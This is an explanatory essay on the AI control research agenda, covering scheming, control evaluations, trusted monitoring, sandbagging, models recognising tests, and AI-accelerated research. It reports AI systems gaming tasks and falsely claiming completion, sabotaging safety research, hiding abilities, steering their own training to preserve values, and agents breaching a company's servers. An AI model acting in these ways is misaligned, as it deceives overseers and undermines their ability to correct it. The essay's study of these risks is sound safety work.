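# The AI control research agenda as a bet on early transformative AI

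## What is AI control, and in what sense is it a bet?

AI control is an approach to AI safety that aims to keep an AI system from causing a catastrophe even if the system is deliberately working against its developers. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that researches AI safety and security, introduced the approach in December 2023. Its proponents assume that attempts to give the AI good motives may have failed without anyone noticing, so they look for ways to get valuable work out of it without relying on its motives. The approach is meant for the period when AI systems first become able to cause a catastrophe or do most of the work of human researchers. Its proponents say it will not work for systems far beyond human experts in nearly every field.

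The first publication, *AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion*, by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, tested ways of getting useful code from a model that might be hiding flaws in that code. The next month, on 24 January 2024, Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, now chief executive of Redwood Research, made the wider argument in *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, an essay posted on the internet forum LessWrong. Most of the basic vocabulary comes from this essay, and Redwood's *Reading List* (2025) puts it first among the texts for newcomers.

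### Scheming, and two defences against it

AI control addresses the danger of scheming, in which an AI hides its aims and chooses its actions so as to gain power later. Concealment makes scheming harder to deal with than other faults. A model that games a test for a higher score is also faulty, but it has no reason to sabotage an investigation into the fault. A schemer would behave well because it was being inspected, and Redwood Research expects it to sabotage the experiments developers run to find out whether it is safe.

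An AI can do real damage without scheming. Redwood Research's home page, *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* (2026), lists an investigation of a possible example, a hack lasting several days in which agents built by OpenAI coordinated on an unsanctioned message board to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in alone does not show whether the agents were scheming, because that depends on what they were trying to achieve.

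A developer has two lines of defence against a schemer, alignment and control. Alignment, in its usual broad sense, means giving an AI motives that do not lead it to try to cause harm or seize power. Redwood Research uses the word more narrowly, to mean ensuring that a model is not scheming. Control means the measures intended to prevent a catastrophe even if the AI is scheming and trying to defeat them. In episode 27 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Shlegeris described the difference as one between being safe because the models do not try to cause problems and being safe because they fail even when they try as hard as they can.

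A company with valuable secrets and several thousand employees faces a similar problem. It should interview them carefully and check their backgrounds, but it can never be sure that none of them works for a rival or a foreign government. So it also limits what a disloyal employee could do, by requiring a second person to approve sensitive changes, giving few people the important keys, and having someone read the logs. The background checks correspond to alignment and the other precautions to control. Redwood Research wants AI developers to reason about their own models as a good security team reasons about staff. Developers would list the attackers who might plausibly exist, name what must never happen, such as the model's weights (the files that make up the trained model) leaving the company's servers, and argue that it will not happen even if the attackers choose their best available strategy.

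The comparison breaks down at an important point, which Shlegeris raised in an interview of April 2025 with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. Probably fewer than one in a hundred of Google's employees are spies, he said, so when one employee reviews another's proposal, the reviewer is almost certainly honest. Copies of a single AI model resemble one another far more closely than employees do. Either none of them is scheming or, most likely, all of them are, and a second copy is then a poor choice of reviewer. (Other differences favour the developer. Spies go home in the evening and can talk to their handlers, while a company decides almost everything that reaches its AI.)

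This is why the control literature emphasises trusted labour, meaning the people, and the AI models too weak to be plausible schemers, that a developer uses to check a stronger model. "Trusted" is slightly misleading, because confidence in the weaker model rests on its lack of ability and not on its character. In 2024 the standard example was GPT-4, which Shlegeris thought was not clever enough to be scheming over the long term.

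The two defences fit together in a small piece of arithmetic:

risk of catastrophe from scheming = P(the model schemes) × P(catastrophe, if it schemes)

A catastrophe caused by a scheming model requires both alignment and control to fail. Alignment work tries to lower the chance that a model schemes, while control tries to lower the chance that a scheming model causes a catastrophe. In an example from Redwood Research, if there is a 10% chance that the model schemes, and control reduces the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model to 10%, the overall risk is 1%.

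To estimate the second factor, a developer would run a control evaluation, a test of whether its safety measures would hold if the model tried to defeat them. A team of people plays the attacker, looks for the most damaging strategy the model could follow, and measures whether the model can carry it out. Because the evaluators test only what the model could do, they do not need to find out what it wants, which a schemer would lie about. They also count it as a success if the developer catches the AI in the attempt before any catastrophe, since the incident could serve as a warning shot that leads people to take the danger seriously.

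AI control sounds similar to an older idea called boxing. About a decade before the control agenda, people discussing boxing usually pictured an enormously powerful AI with almost no access to the outside world. Greenblatt told AXRP that one could in some sense rename control "boxing", but that the name would mislead. He and Shlegeris have in mind systems with abilities closer to those of people and with fairly broad permissions, because without permissions the systems could do little of the work they are run to do.

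### Early transformative AI

Early transformative AI is the first AI able to speed up work, mostly research, enough to change the risk from later AI. Redwood Research calls this "transformatively useful AI" and defines it as AI "capable of substantially reducing risk from subsequent AIs". A system could earn a great deal of money without meeting that definition.

Shlegeris described to 80,000 Hours how this might look inside an AI company, perhaps in 2028. In his scenario, the company has about 1,000 research staff and about 100,000 copies of its newest model running in parallel, each working about 16 times faster than a person. The copies write code, run experiments and help to train the next model, so they hold permissions that no company would give to a stranger. If their speed counts in full, they supply about 1,600 times as much labour as the staff.

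To say when control is both needed and possible, Redwood Research distinguishes three properties that an AI system may have:

1. Very dangerous: able to cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably permanent) if nobody takes countermeasures.
2. Transformatively useful: able to reduce the risk from later AIs substantially if its developers put it fully to work, probably by speeding up research and development and some other tasks by a large factor, "perhaps 30x".
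3. Uncontrollable: so good at evading control measures, or at sabotaging control evaluations, that keeping it under control is not feasible.

In this list, "uncontrollable" means that if the AI's motives were bad, no measures the developer could practically take would stop it. An AI with excellent motives could therefore be uncontrollable and still be perfectly safe. The definition considers only practical measures because a developer could control almost any AI by switching it off or checking every output for months, but the AI would then be of little use. The clause about evaluations matters because a developer whose model can spoil the tests might believe it has control when it has lost it.

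Redwood's central expectation is that, as developers build more capable models, they will reach some that are very dangerous and transformatively useful before they reach any that are uncontrollable. The control window is the period in which AI is already transformatively useful and can still be controlled. Developers can do without control while models are too weak to be very dangerous, and once models are uncontrollable, developers have to rely on the models' motives or refrain from building them. If the first transformatively useful model were already uncontrollable, there would be no control window, and the agenda would lose its main target.

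### Why it is a bet

AI control is a bet in the sense that researchers commit their time to one stage of AI development before they know how long it will last or whether it will come in the form they expect. Few people work on control, and Redwood Research had nine staff when Shlegeris spoke to 80,000 Hours. Time they spend on defences around a roughly human-level model is unavailable for studying the motives of a vastly stronger one. Redwood sees a "moderate level of transfer" from control to other safety problems, such as better oversight of models that game their tests, but much of the work is useful only for the stage it was designed for.

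There are really two decisions here. An AI company has to decide whether to run its models under control measures, and a researcher has to decide whether to spend time on inventing and testing better ones. The company's decision looks more like buying a safeguard. It has the model in front of it and will want any precaution that is cheap enough. The word "bet" suits the researcher's decision better, because it comes earlier and rules more out. (In its *Reading List* Redwood files only its contingency plans and more speculative projects under "Spreading our bets". Control techniques appear there as "the main plan".)

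Whoever makes the bet is wagering on three things.

The first bet is that scheming is a serious possibility, though not necessarily a likely one. In the arithmetic above, control is very valuable at a 10% chance of scheming and has almost no value at one in a million. Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that he would be surprised if anyone could get their estimate of that chance below 5% by the time AIs are automating AI research. Redwood Research describes two views that would justify rejecting this bet. One is that AIs are extremely unlikely to scheme even if developers hardly try to prevent it. The other is that preventing scheming will take effort, but developers will try hard and quite probably succeed.

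Control is also a bet that the first dangerous models are worth preparing for separately from much stronger AI. That is true only if advance work changes how that stage goes. It would not if control were so easy that ordinary computer security and some human supervision were enough, or so hard that a company's best efforts barely lowered the risk. The bet requires an important level of capability between those extremes, where a developer that has prepared is noticeably safer than one that has not. It does not require early models to be the main danger. Shlegeris thinks they probably are not, and says that most of the risk of an AI takeover may come from smarter systems than the ones he works on.

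Given that admission, the bet depends heavily on the third wager, that people will use the time gained well. Control lets a developer use a large amount of capable labour for a while, but it does nothing to make the next, stronger model safe, so somebody has to direct that labour at the problems to come. Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher and grantmaker, described the hope in an interview with Wiblin recorded in October 2025. Early transformative systems would help to control and align the next generation, which would do the same for the one after it. Eventually people would hand over safety work to AIs they have good reason to trust.

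AI labour that could reduce later risk, as Redwood's definition requires, may not end up reducing it. The labour could be used to make AI more capable, or it could go into safety research and produce slop, work that looks sound to reviewers but isn't, even though no AI meant to deceive them. Time may also be short. Cotra thinks the interval between AI that automates AI research and uncontrollably powerful superintelligence could be a year or less, and according to Wiblin, no leading AI company had committed to redirecting a specific share of its AI labour to safety as of that interview. A company could win the first two wagers, keep a scheming model under control throughout the control window, and still end up with a stronger model that it can neither control nor trust.

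## Why prepare for the first dangerous or research-capable models?

Redwood Research focuses on these models partly because it expects the skills that make an AI useful for research to also make it dangerous. To identify these skills, Redwood started from a list by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI strategy, of jobs that could lower the risk from later AI. They include making stronger systems safe, finding and patching security holes, and watching for other AIs that misbehave. Redwood expects the first AI that could drastically speed up all of this work to have broad knowledge, make complicated plans, write software, reason about research and communicate well. It also expects this AI to have situational awareness, meaning that it knows what it is, who runs it and what is going on around it.

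### Useful and dangerous for the same reasons

An AI would need much the same skills to escape its developer. A model that can plan a month of experiments and keep hundreds of jobs running on a company's computers already has much of what it would need to keep a copy of itself running elsewhere. Redwood judges the tasks on Karnofsky's list to be about as hard as surviving as an independent agent and quickly gaining power. It concludes that a transformatively useful AI will probably also be very dangerous unless someone takes countermeasures.

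A very useful AI is probably dangerous, but the reverse may not hold. A model could be excellent at breaking into computers and poor at choosing research questions. The developer would then need protection before it had much to gain from the model, which would still be a reason to prepare early.

The agenda would be harder to justify if developers could get transformative research help from models too weak to do serious harm. They could use those models to prepare for whatever came later, without needing to control them. Redwood's list of skills gives reason to doubt that this will happen, but doesn't prove that it won't. Redwood compared the difficulty of tasks that no AI could yet do, and assumed that a single general system would do most of the work. The link between usefulness and danger would be weaker if a developer could split the research among narrow tools.

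A dangerous ability does harm only if a person or the AI itself misuses it. Redwood focuses on misuse by the AI, specifically scheming, because a scheming AI would be so hard to deal with. This doesn't tell us how often scheming will occur, and Redwood wrote the essay for readers who already think the risk is substantial.

The list of skills suggests why worries about scheming should begin with these models. To scheme, an AI has to plan well ahead and understand that people are testing it. A model that can do advanced research can probably do both. It might have good motives, but its developers could no longer trust it on the grounds that it is too weak to scheme, as they do with the less capable models they use as trusted labour.

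A research-capable model could also do great harm without seizing anything, by corrupting the safety work that the next model depends on. Redwood Research calls this research sabotage and treats it as a "diffuse" threat, meaning that a catastrophe takes many separate failures, each of which is only weak evidence of bad intent. When a model runs a safety experiment that gives a misleading answer, the result looks like the mistakes honest researchers often make, whereas anyone who discovers that a model has stolen its own weights knows that something is badly wrong.

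The damage from sabotage could outlast the model that did it. Developers might train a stronger system using a safety method that did not work, and discover the problem only when the new system was too capable to correct. So Shlegeris can consistently say that most of the danger may come from later systems and still focus on earlier ones. Redwood says it aims most of its work at scenarios in which AI automates AI research.

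Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, described a broader version of this danger in a 2024 dialogue with Greenblatt, *How useful is "AI Control" as a framing on AI X-Risk?* He argued that if people work with scheming AIs every day, one of the AIs' main objectives will be to make those people reason less clearly about alignment. For example, a model might set a company's staff against one another by complaining that each inspection violated its dignity. Greenblatt took the concern seriously but thought that AIs would find it hard to do this consistently without training removing the behaviour, and that catching one trying would be very valuable.

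### Leaving later problems to later researchers

In the dialogue, Greenblatt answers the case for working directly on stronger, more dangerous systems by saying that "it's hard to compete with future AI researchers". People today might make some progress on the problem of AI too capable to control. But if future researchers, with AI to help them, will be far more capable in aggregate than researchers are now, they could do that work later instead.

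Later researchers will still need a way to use their AI helpers without the helpers sabotaging the work or causing a catastrophe. Greenblatt thinks people should work on this now, because those researchers will need it before they can safely use much of the extra labour.

An example in Redwood's essay gives an idea of how large the later researchers' advantage might be. A lab has 30 years of research to do before it has made all earlier work obsolete, and its AI speeds up research 30 times. It also needs three months to set up its control scheme and other safety measures, and the AI does not shorten those. The total is:

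30 years ÷ 30 + 3 months = 1 year and 3 months

If the AI sped up research 3,000 times, the research would take about four days, but the set-up would still take three months. Redwood therefore argues that there is less to gain from rushing to more powerful AI than one might think. The set-up time also affects what is worth researching now. With a 30-fold speed-up, a year of today's work on the distant problem saves later researchers about 12 days, whereas cutting a month from the set-up time saves them a full month.

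The result depends heavily on the figure of 30, which Redwood assumed for the example. If AI only doubled the speed of research, a year of work today would save six months later, and waiting would be much harder to justify. The speed-up might also be smallest on the research that matters most, because an AI can run a clearly defined experiment many times but may help much less with a question when experts cannot agree what a good answer would look like. Later researchers also need enough time to benefit from the speed-up. Greenblatt did not want to rely on one outcome, and said some research should address the case in which control fails even for the weakest very useful AIs.

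A commenter on the dialogue objected to the idea of competing with future researchers, arguing that they will have only the tools that today's researchers build for them. If James Watt and his contemporaries had lived a century later, the commenter wrote, the work of making steam engines run well would simply have started later. Greenblatt replied that he meant something similar: today's researchers should mostly make sure that later ones can use early transformative AI safely and productively. He added that other people will build many of the general research tools anyway, for reasons unrelated to safety.

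The commenter also thought it worth leaving later researchers a stock of ideas to pursue, including ones that had failed. Greenblatt agreed that the field should probably diversify, but said that it lacks the resources to follow every good direction. Both wanted to equip later researchers, but they differed on how much an early start on the hardest questions would help.

Habryka worried that this argument would let people put off planning for very powerful AIs. It reminded him of the familiar reasoning that nobody needs a plan yet, because everyone will be better placed to make one once the AIs exist, so people might as well build them and see. He wanted to put "huge warning flags" around such reasoning, which he thought roughly described OpenAI's superalignment plan, a programme to use AI systems to help align stronger ones. He thought people generally make a lot of mistakes when they reason,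 "Let's make ourselves smarter first."

Greenblatt agreed that people need a plan and thought it would be embarrassing not to have one. He also wanted researchers to start now on all the work they hope to give to AIs, partly to prove that it can succeed. He guessed that seriously restricting AI scaling right away would be better still, if that were feasible.

His answer meets much of Habryka's objection, but it limits what the argument from later researchers can support. To hand a problem to AI, people must know what to ask for and be able to recognise a good answer, and they are unlikely to learn that without working on the problem themselves. So the argument supports spending less effort now on solving the later problems outright, but not neglecting them. Greenblatt suggested several uses for controlled AIs in the dialogue, but the two men ran out of time before discussing in detail what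 the AIs would do and whether it would be enough.

### Have these models arrived?

AI was doing a good deal of AI research by late 2026, although the companies' figures measure different things. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028, towards which OpenAI says it is "making strong progress", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

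Anthropic estimates that its Claude models led 26% of its AI R&D work in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from less than 1% in February on the company's R&D Automation Index. People still supervise the work, so "leads" suggests more independence than Claude has. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings.

Measures of what individual employees produce have risen much more. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company said this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because counting lines ignores quality. The Indian Express reports that, in informal polls and interviews, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive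 as they would be without AI. Such estimates deserve suspicion. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thought an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

Whether the models themselves are improving faster matters more for the control window. METR investigated this at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewing staff and examining internal data. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

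METR's main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure built from benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the company's score had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it, mostly by assisting human researchers. If people had become 12 times as productive but progress had only doubled, that would suggest something other than their labour was limiting progress. The simpler explanation is that they overestimated how much more productive they had become.

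There are several reasons to be careful with the doubling:

- Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave METR anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4 times, according to Bot Mutiny.
- The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports both caveats.
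- Outsiders cannot check much of the work. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

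Anthropic's position changed during the autumn. Its safety policy includes a threshold for AI research that the company can meet in two ways. One is a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the baseline pace of progress, provided that AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend looks likely to bring even greater acceleration. In August the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two.

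Whether the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold was a close judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that they had, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. METR calculated that the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97.

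On 10 November Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company says it relied on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. Expectations are worth counting because by the time benchmark scores show that research has sped up, the research behind them is already finished. But Zinner points out that Anthropic has not named the future models or published enough of its forecasts for readers to judge the decision.

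Even if one accepts the doubling, it is far below the "perhaps 30x" in Redwood's description of transformatively useful AI. The two numbers also measure somewhat different things, because METR compared how fast one company's models improved in two periods, not how much AI speeds up the research itself. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, so AI may have been contributing substantially to research before it became very dangerous. This is mild evidence that some of the benefit can come before the danger, though the models helped far less than the AI that Redwood's argument concerns.

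The change has nevertheless come faster than the agenda's leading researchers expected. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed things up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If progress continues to exceed such forecasts, there will be less time to prepare than he and Shlegeris allowed for, and work that takes several years to produce results may come too late for the models it was meant for.

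The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic don't show whether the target has arrived by Redwood's definition, which depends on whether AI can substantially reduce the risk from its successors. METR measured how fast Anthropic's models gain capabilities. A company can double that rate without speeding up its safety research, and its safety researchers would then have half as long to prepare for each new level of capability.

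## Why plan for safety despite scheming instead of relying on alignment?

When new models arrive faster, a developer has less time to decide whether each one is safe, so it matters which kinds of safety the developer can check. Redwood Research favours control largely because it is easier to check than alignment, which depends on goals that a scheming model would hide. Control depends on what the model can do.

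### Testing abilities and testing motives

Suppose a company gives a new model 10,000 opportunities to steal data and the model takes none of them. An aligned model would do the same, but so would a schemer that suspected a test and decided to wait. The company could not find out which one it had by running another 10,000 trials. Redwood Research concluded in 2024 that no existing technique could settle whether a model was scheming, though a future breakthrough might.

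Training the bad behaviour away doesn't solve the problem. If a developer catches a model doing something terrible and trains it until it stops, the model may now have better motives, or it may just be better at hiding. Greenblatt made this point in the AXRP interview *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt*. He added that researchers often can't tell whether a measure, such as better feedback in training, will make a model more or less likely to work against its developers.

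Experiments on alignment methods have the same weakness. In an example from Redwood, a researcher trains a model to do harmful things in certain situations, then trains it to be honest about another subject and checks whether it now admits to the harmful things. If it does, the honesty training seems to work. But a model that was scheming from the start might confess so that the researcher would trust a method that does not work.

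A control evaluation avoids much of this difficulty. Suppose a developer relies on human reviewers to catch flaws that a model has deliberately planted in its code. The developer needs to know whether the model can write a flaw that the reviewers would miss. Its red team, which plays the attacker, trains the model to write such flaws and counts how often it succeeds. If the model cannot do it even with this help, the developer can rule out that attack. Developers already test for dangerous abilities. METR, for example, investigated whether GPT-4 and Claude 2 could copy themselves and keep running on their own. Redwood regards control evaluations as an extension of such tests, in which the dangerous ability is defeating the developer's safeguards.

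A schemer could fail these tests deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Redwood responds that testers can train the model on the task rather than rely on its cooperation, and thinks a model would struggle to hold back its abilities throughout such training. Testers can also estimate what the model should be capable of from smaller models or similar tasks. The red team has months to work, colleagues to consult and as many attempts as it wants, while a deployed model knows less about the safeguards and may not get a second try.

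thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suggests another protection, which is that abilities tend to go together. A model that did well at nearly everything and strangely badly at one dangerous task would look suspicious. Anthropic's staff found no explicit sandbagging by Claude Opus 4.6, but they conceded that their assessment could easily miss a subtle kind that the model never put into words. So tests of ability can mislead too. The advantage is that testers can push a model towards its best performance and see the result, and nobody has a comparable way to push a model into revealing what it wants.

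### How much risk remains with two defences?

Redwood thinks even a good control evaluation can understate the risk. If the evaluation puts the chance of catastrophe below 1%, assuming the model is scheming, Redwood would guess the real figure is more like 5% to 20%, because the red team may have missed an attack or the model may be more capable than it appeared.

For the other factor, the chance that the model schemes, a figure of 25% will do for illustration. It is close to the 30% that Shlegeris used as his starting estimate in an example in *Buck Shlegeris on controlling AI that wants to take over* (2025). The range is then:

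25% × 5% = 1.25%

25% × 20% = 5%

The risk would be 25% if there were no safeguards and a schemer were certain to succeed. Control has made the company 5 to 20 times safer.

If the company trusted its evaluation, it would put the risk below 0.25%. Most of the remaining risk therefore comes from the possibility that the evaluation is wrong, and adding enough safeguards to cut the measured figure from 1% to 0.1% wouldn't reduce this risk much. The company would do better to improve the evaluation or make scheming less likely. To get the total risk down to 1%, the chance of scheming would have to be 20% if the evaluation was fairly reliable and 5% if it was not.

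Multiplying the two figures does not require alignment and control to fail independently, because the second figure already assumes that the model is scheming. But a schemer that has fooled the company's alignment tests is probably better at deception than a typical one, and the control evaluation has to allow for that.

The calculation also leaves out several things:

- It covers one model. If a company built five in succession, each with an independent 5% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 23%. At 1.25% each it would be about 6%.
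- It counts catching the AI as a success. Redwood suggests making an educated guess about what happens afterwards, when the company might shut the model down or might carry on using it.
- It assumes that the company really uses the safeguards it tested, including on a busy day when they are holding up an important experiment.
- It covers only scheming, so it ignores disasters that an AI could cause without meaning to.

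The 25% is the least reliable of these numbers. A developer can improve its estimate of the second factor by testing harder, but it has no similar way to measure the first. This is an argument for control, because the developer can work on the second factor without agreement about the first. The uncertainty in the 25% also makes the final percentage less precise than it looks.

### What control would cost

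Redwood claimed in 2024 that companies could control early transformative AI without a fundamental research breakthrough. They would need careful people, a lot of engineering and serious support from management, but they could build the safeguards from existing methods and improve them by repeatedly trying to break them. Redwood called such strategies "ready-to-go". It was not sure that anything better would arrive in time, and thought that research that might make control unnecessary could still be unfinished after ten years.

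By February 2025 Shlegeris was describing the problem as a list of about 40 things to do, none of which seemed especially hard, but he said companies were not on track to do them.

Redwood's estimate of the resources needed for control was similarly rough. Controlling a model as weak as GPT-4 would take few. Once AI had made a company run twice as fast, Redwood guessed in 2024, keeping control might take 10% of the company's resources. If the company's output fell in proportion, it would still be working at 1.8 times its original speed. Redwood acknowledged that nobody had yet seriously tried to find efficient ways of doing this, so the 10% could be badly wrong in either direction. In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for a doubled pace of progress, which suggests that companies may soon be able to replace the guess with actual figures.

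A company in a race might be unwilling to give up even 10% of its resources. Shlegeris said people used to imagine that regulators would restrain AI companies and that the companies themselves would be anxious not to be reckless. In that world, it would be much better not to depend on control. He now expects developers to be more rushed and to spend less on safety, which is partly why he wants safeguards that are cheap and ready to use. But the same pressure could lead a company to skip those too. The argument for control therefore depends on companies being too hurried to solve alignment but still willing to give up perhaps a tenth of their resources. Such companies could well exist, since paying for a known precaution is easier than waiting for a discovery, but this is a fairly narrow range of behaviour to count on.

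### Why Redwood still wants alignment

Redwood strongly prefers companies to use both alignment and control. One reason is that a lower chance of scheming makes up for errors in the control evaluation that nobody knows how to remove. Another is that control will eventually fail against stronger AI, and by then the models will need good motives.

Redwood allows for emergencies in which a company has only one defence and doing nothing would be very dangerous. The company might then use control measures to run a model it knew to be badly misaligned, or run a model without control if it had some evidence that the model was not severely misaligned.

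Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, sets a different standard in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). Apollo thinks developers need to be able to make four claims to continue safely: that training did not encourage the model to subvert them, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never attempted it while the company was using it internally, and that they would detect any reasoning about subversion. Redwood could tolerate a failure of the first three, at least for a while, as long as the model's attempts did not succeed. Apollo's standard is stricter, but the first two claims depend on the kind of evidence about motives that Redwood thinks a schemer could fake.

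Because the two defences work differently, Redwood objects to calling a model "aligned" when the developer has only made it safe to use. If a model is safe because people limit its permissions and check its work, they have to keep doing so, but calling it aligned suggests that they can relax. A manager who reads "aligned" in a safety report could reasonably ask why the company is still paying for the checks, and cancelling them would remove what made the model safe.

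### Do models notice when people test them?

Redwood's case against relying on alignment tests assumes that a model could recognise a test. Models are now quite good at this. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records from tests and real use and asked which came from tests. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test record as more likely to be a test between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each family of commercial models, the newest did best.

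Those models had been prompted to look for tests. Li and colleagues did not measure whether models consider the possibility unprompted, but they cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from mentioning that it might be in a test 20% of the time to 80% over its training. They also cite several experiments in which altering the internal signals associated with recognising a test changed models' behaviour on safety tests.

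A model's failure to mention that it is being tested is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six openly available models and found internal signals that distinguished test questions from ordinary ones. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had noticed. The strength of the signal on a given question barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The models were fairly small, and such a signal need not affect what a model does. Still, a developer who reads only what its model writes could miss many cases where the model recognizes a test. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes this criticism of Anthropic's assessment, and adds that the AI evaluators came largely from the same family as the model they were judging.

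Evaluators have begun to study whether models can tell when they are being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research in a simulated AI company, and also studied whether the models could tell the simulation from real work. Apollo showed in 2024 that leading models were capable of scheming in controlled settings, and in 2025 it worked with OpenAI to find out how well the company's alignment techniques reduced scheming. In 2026 Apollo declined to give a verdict on the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Heidari and colleagues in *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, the model remarked on being tested so often that Apollo considered its own results unreliable.

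A study published in November 2026 found that models can behave worse when they notice a test. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respected warnings with how they behaved in similar real programming sessions, as Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports. All six did worse in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. The models had often misjudged the test's purpose. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material.

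The exact gap may not mean much, because there were only six models and the tests only approximately matched the real sessions. But the result undercuts any simple claim that test awareness makes models look safer than they are. It also supports Redwood's more basic worry, because the models' behaviour depended on what they thought the tester wanted. A schemer would need the same ability to work out what testers want, and would use it to pass their tests.

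Control evaluations suffer less from this, because the testers want the model to attack and can train it to do so. It doesn't matter much if the model realises the attack is an exercise, unless it then holds back.

### Are current models scheming?

A model that recognises tests may not be concealing bad intentions, but Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) describes bad behaviour he saw while working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On long, difficult tasks, the models often stopped early and claimed to have finished. They played down faults in their work and sometimes cheated without making it clear. One of them ran a script to set up some computers, got error messages, and told him the job was done. When he later found that the machines weren't working and asked about it, the model turned out to know that the script had failed. On some kinds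 of very hard task, he saw cheating well over half the time.

Greenblatt does not think this is scheming. He sees no coherent hidden goal and no intentional sabotage, and suspects that the models have picked up a jumble of habits from training in which graders rewarded work that looked good. The models' readiness to own up fits this explanation. If he asked directly whether a model had followed all the instructions, it would typically say at once that it hadn't, which would be odd behaviour for something protecting a long-term plan. (They were not reliably honest even then. He once set up a model so that it had to declare a checklist complete before it could stop, and it sometimes made the declaration falsely.)

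These models are therefore misaligned in the usual broad sense of the word, but they may not be in Redwood's narrower sense, which concerns only scheming. Greenblatt's examples show that companies can fail to give models the motives they intended, but they don't establish how likely it is that a model is working towards power.

They may still tell us something about how scheming could start. Greenblatt's explanation begins with training that rewards a model for gaming its tasks. The company developing the model notices that its models cheat customers too, and looks for training methods that make them behave better when customers use them. This favours models that game their training and behave well elsewhere. A schemer would game its training so that its goals didn't change, and behave well elsewhere so that people would trust it with more. Other kinds of model could also behave this way,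 and Greenblatt thinks that changes to training might greatly reduce the danger. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that this has happened at any company.

Greenblatt's account is based on his own use, and he tended to push the models to the limits of what they could do. He also gave a 70% chance that the problems would shrink greatly within a year on tasks of comparable difficulty. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Opus 4.8 is much less likely than its predecessors to leave flawed code unmentioned. He might discount this, because Anthropic's descriptions of the two models he used had also led him to expect better behaviour than he got.

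An outside comparison from October 2026 found that cheating was still common and that rates varied widely between models. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, put the chance of cheating on its CheatBench test at 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for the next most honest model and 78% for Grok. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the test, warned that companies may be accidentally training models to evade the systems that monitor them.

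Some recent cases come closer to scheming. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5, reproduced in *Claude Fable 5*, describes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and internal evidence that the model was aware it was overstepping. N8 Programs (2026), in *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them*, collects what the essay calls "sparks of scheming", including GPT-6 Astra holding back on safety research and Claude Fable 5.2 trying to steer its own training to preserve its values. N8 Programs does not consider these behaviours coherent or insidious enough to count as full scheming, and notes that some of the models gave well-meaning reasons. GLM-5.3, for instance, cited concern about how dishonest answers would affect future training.

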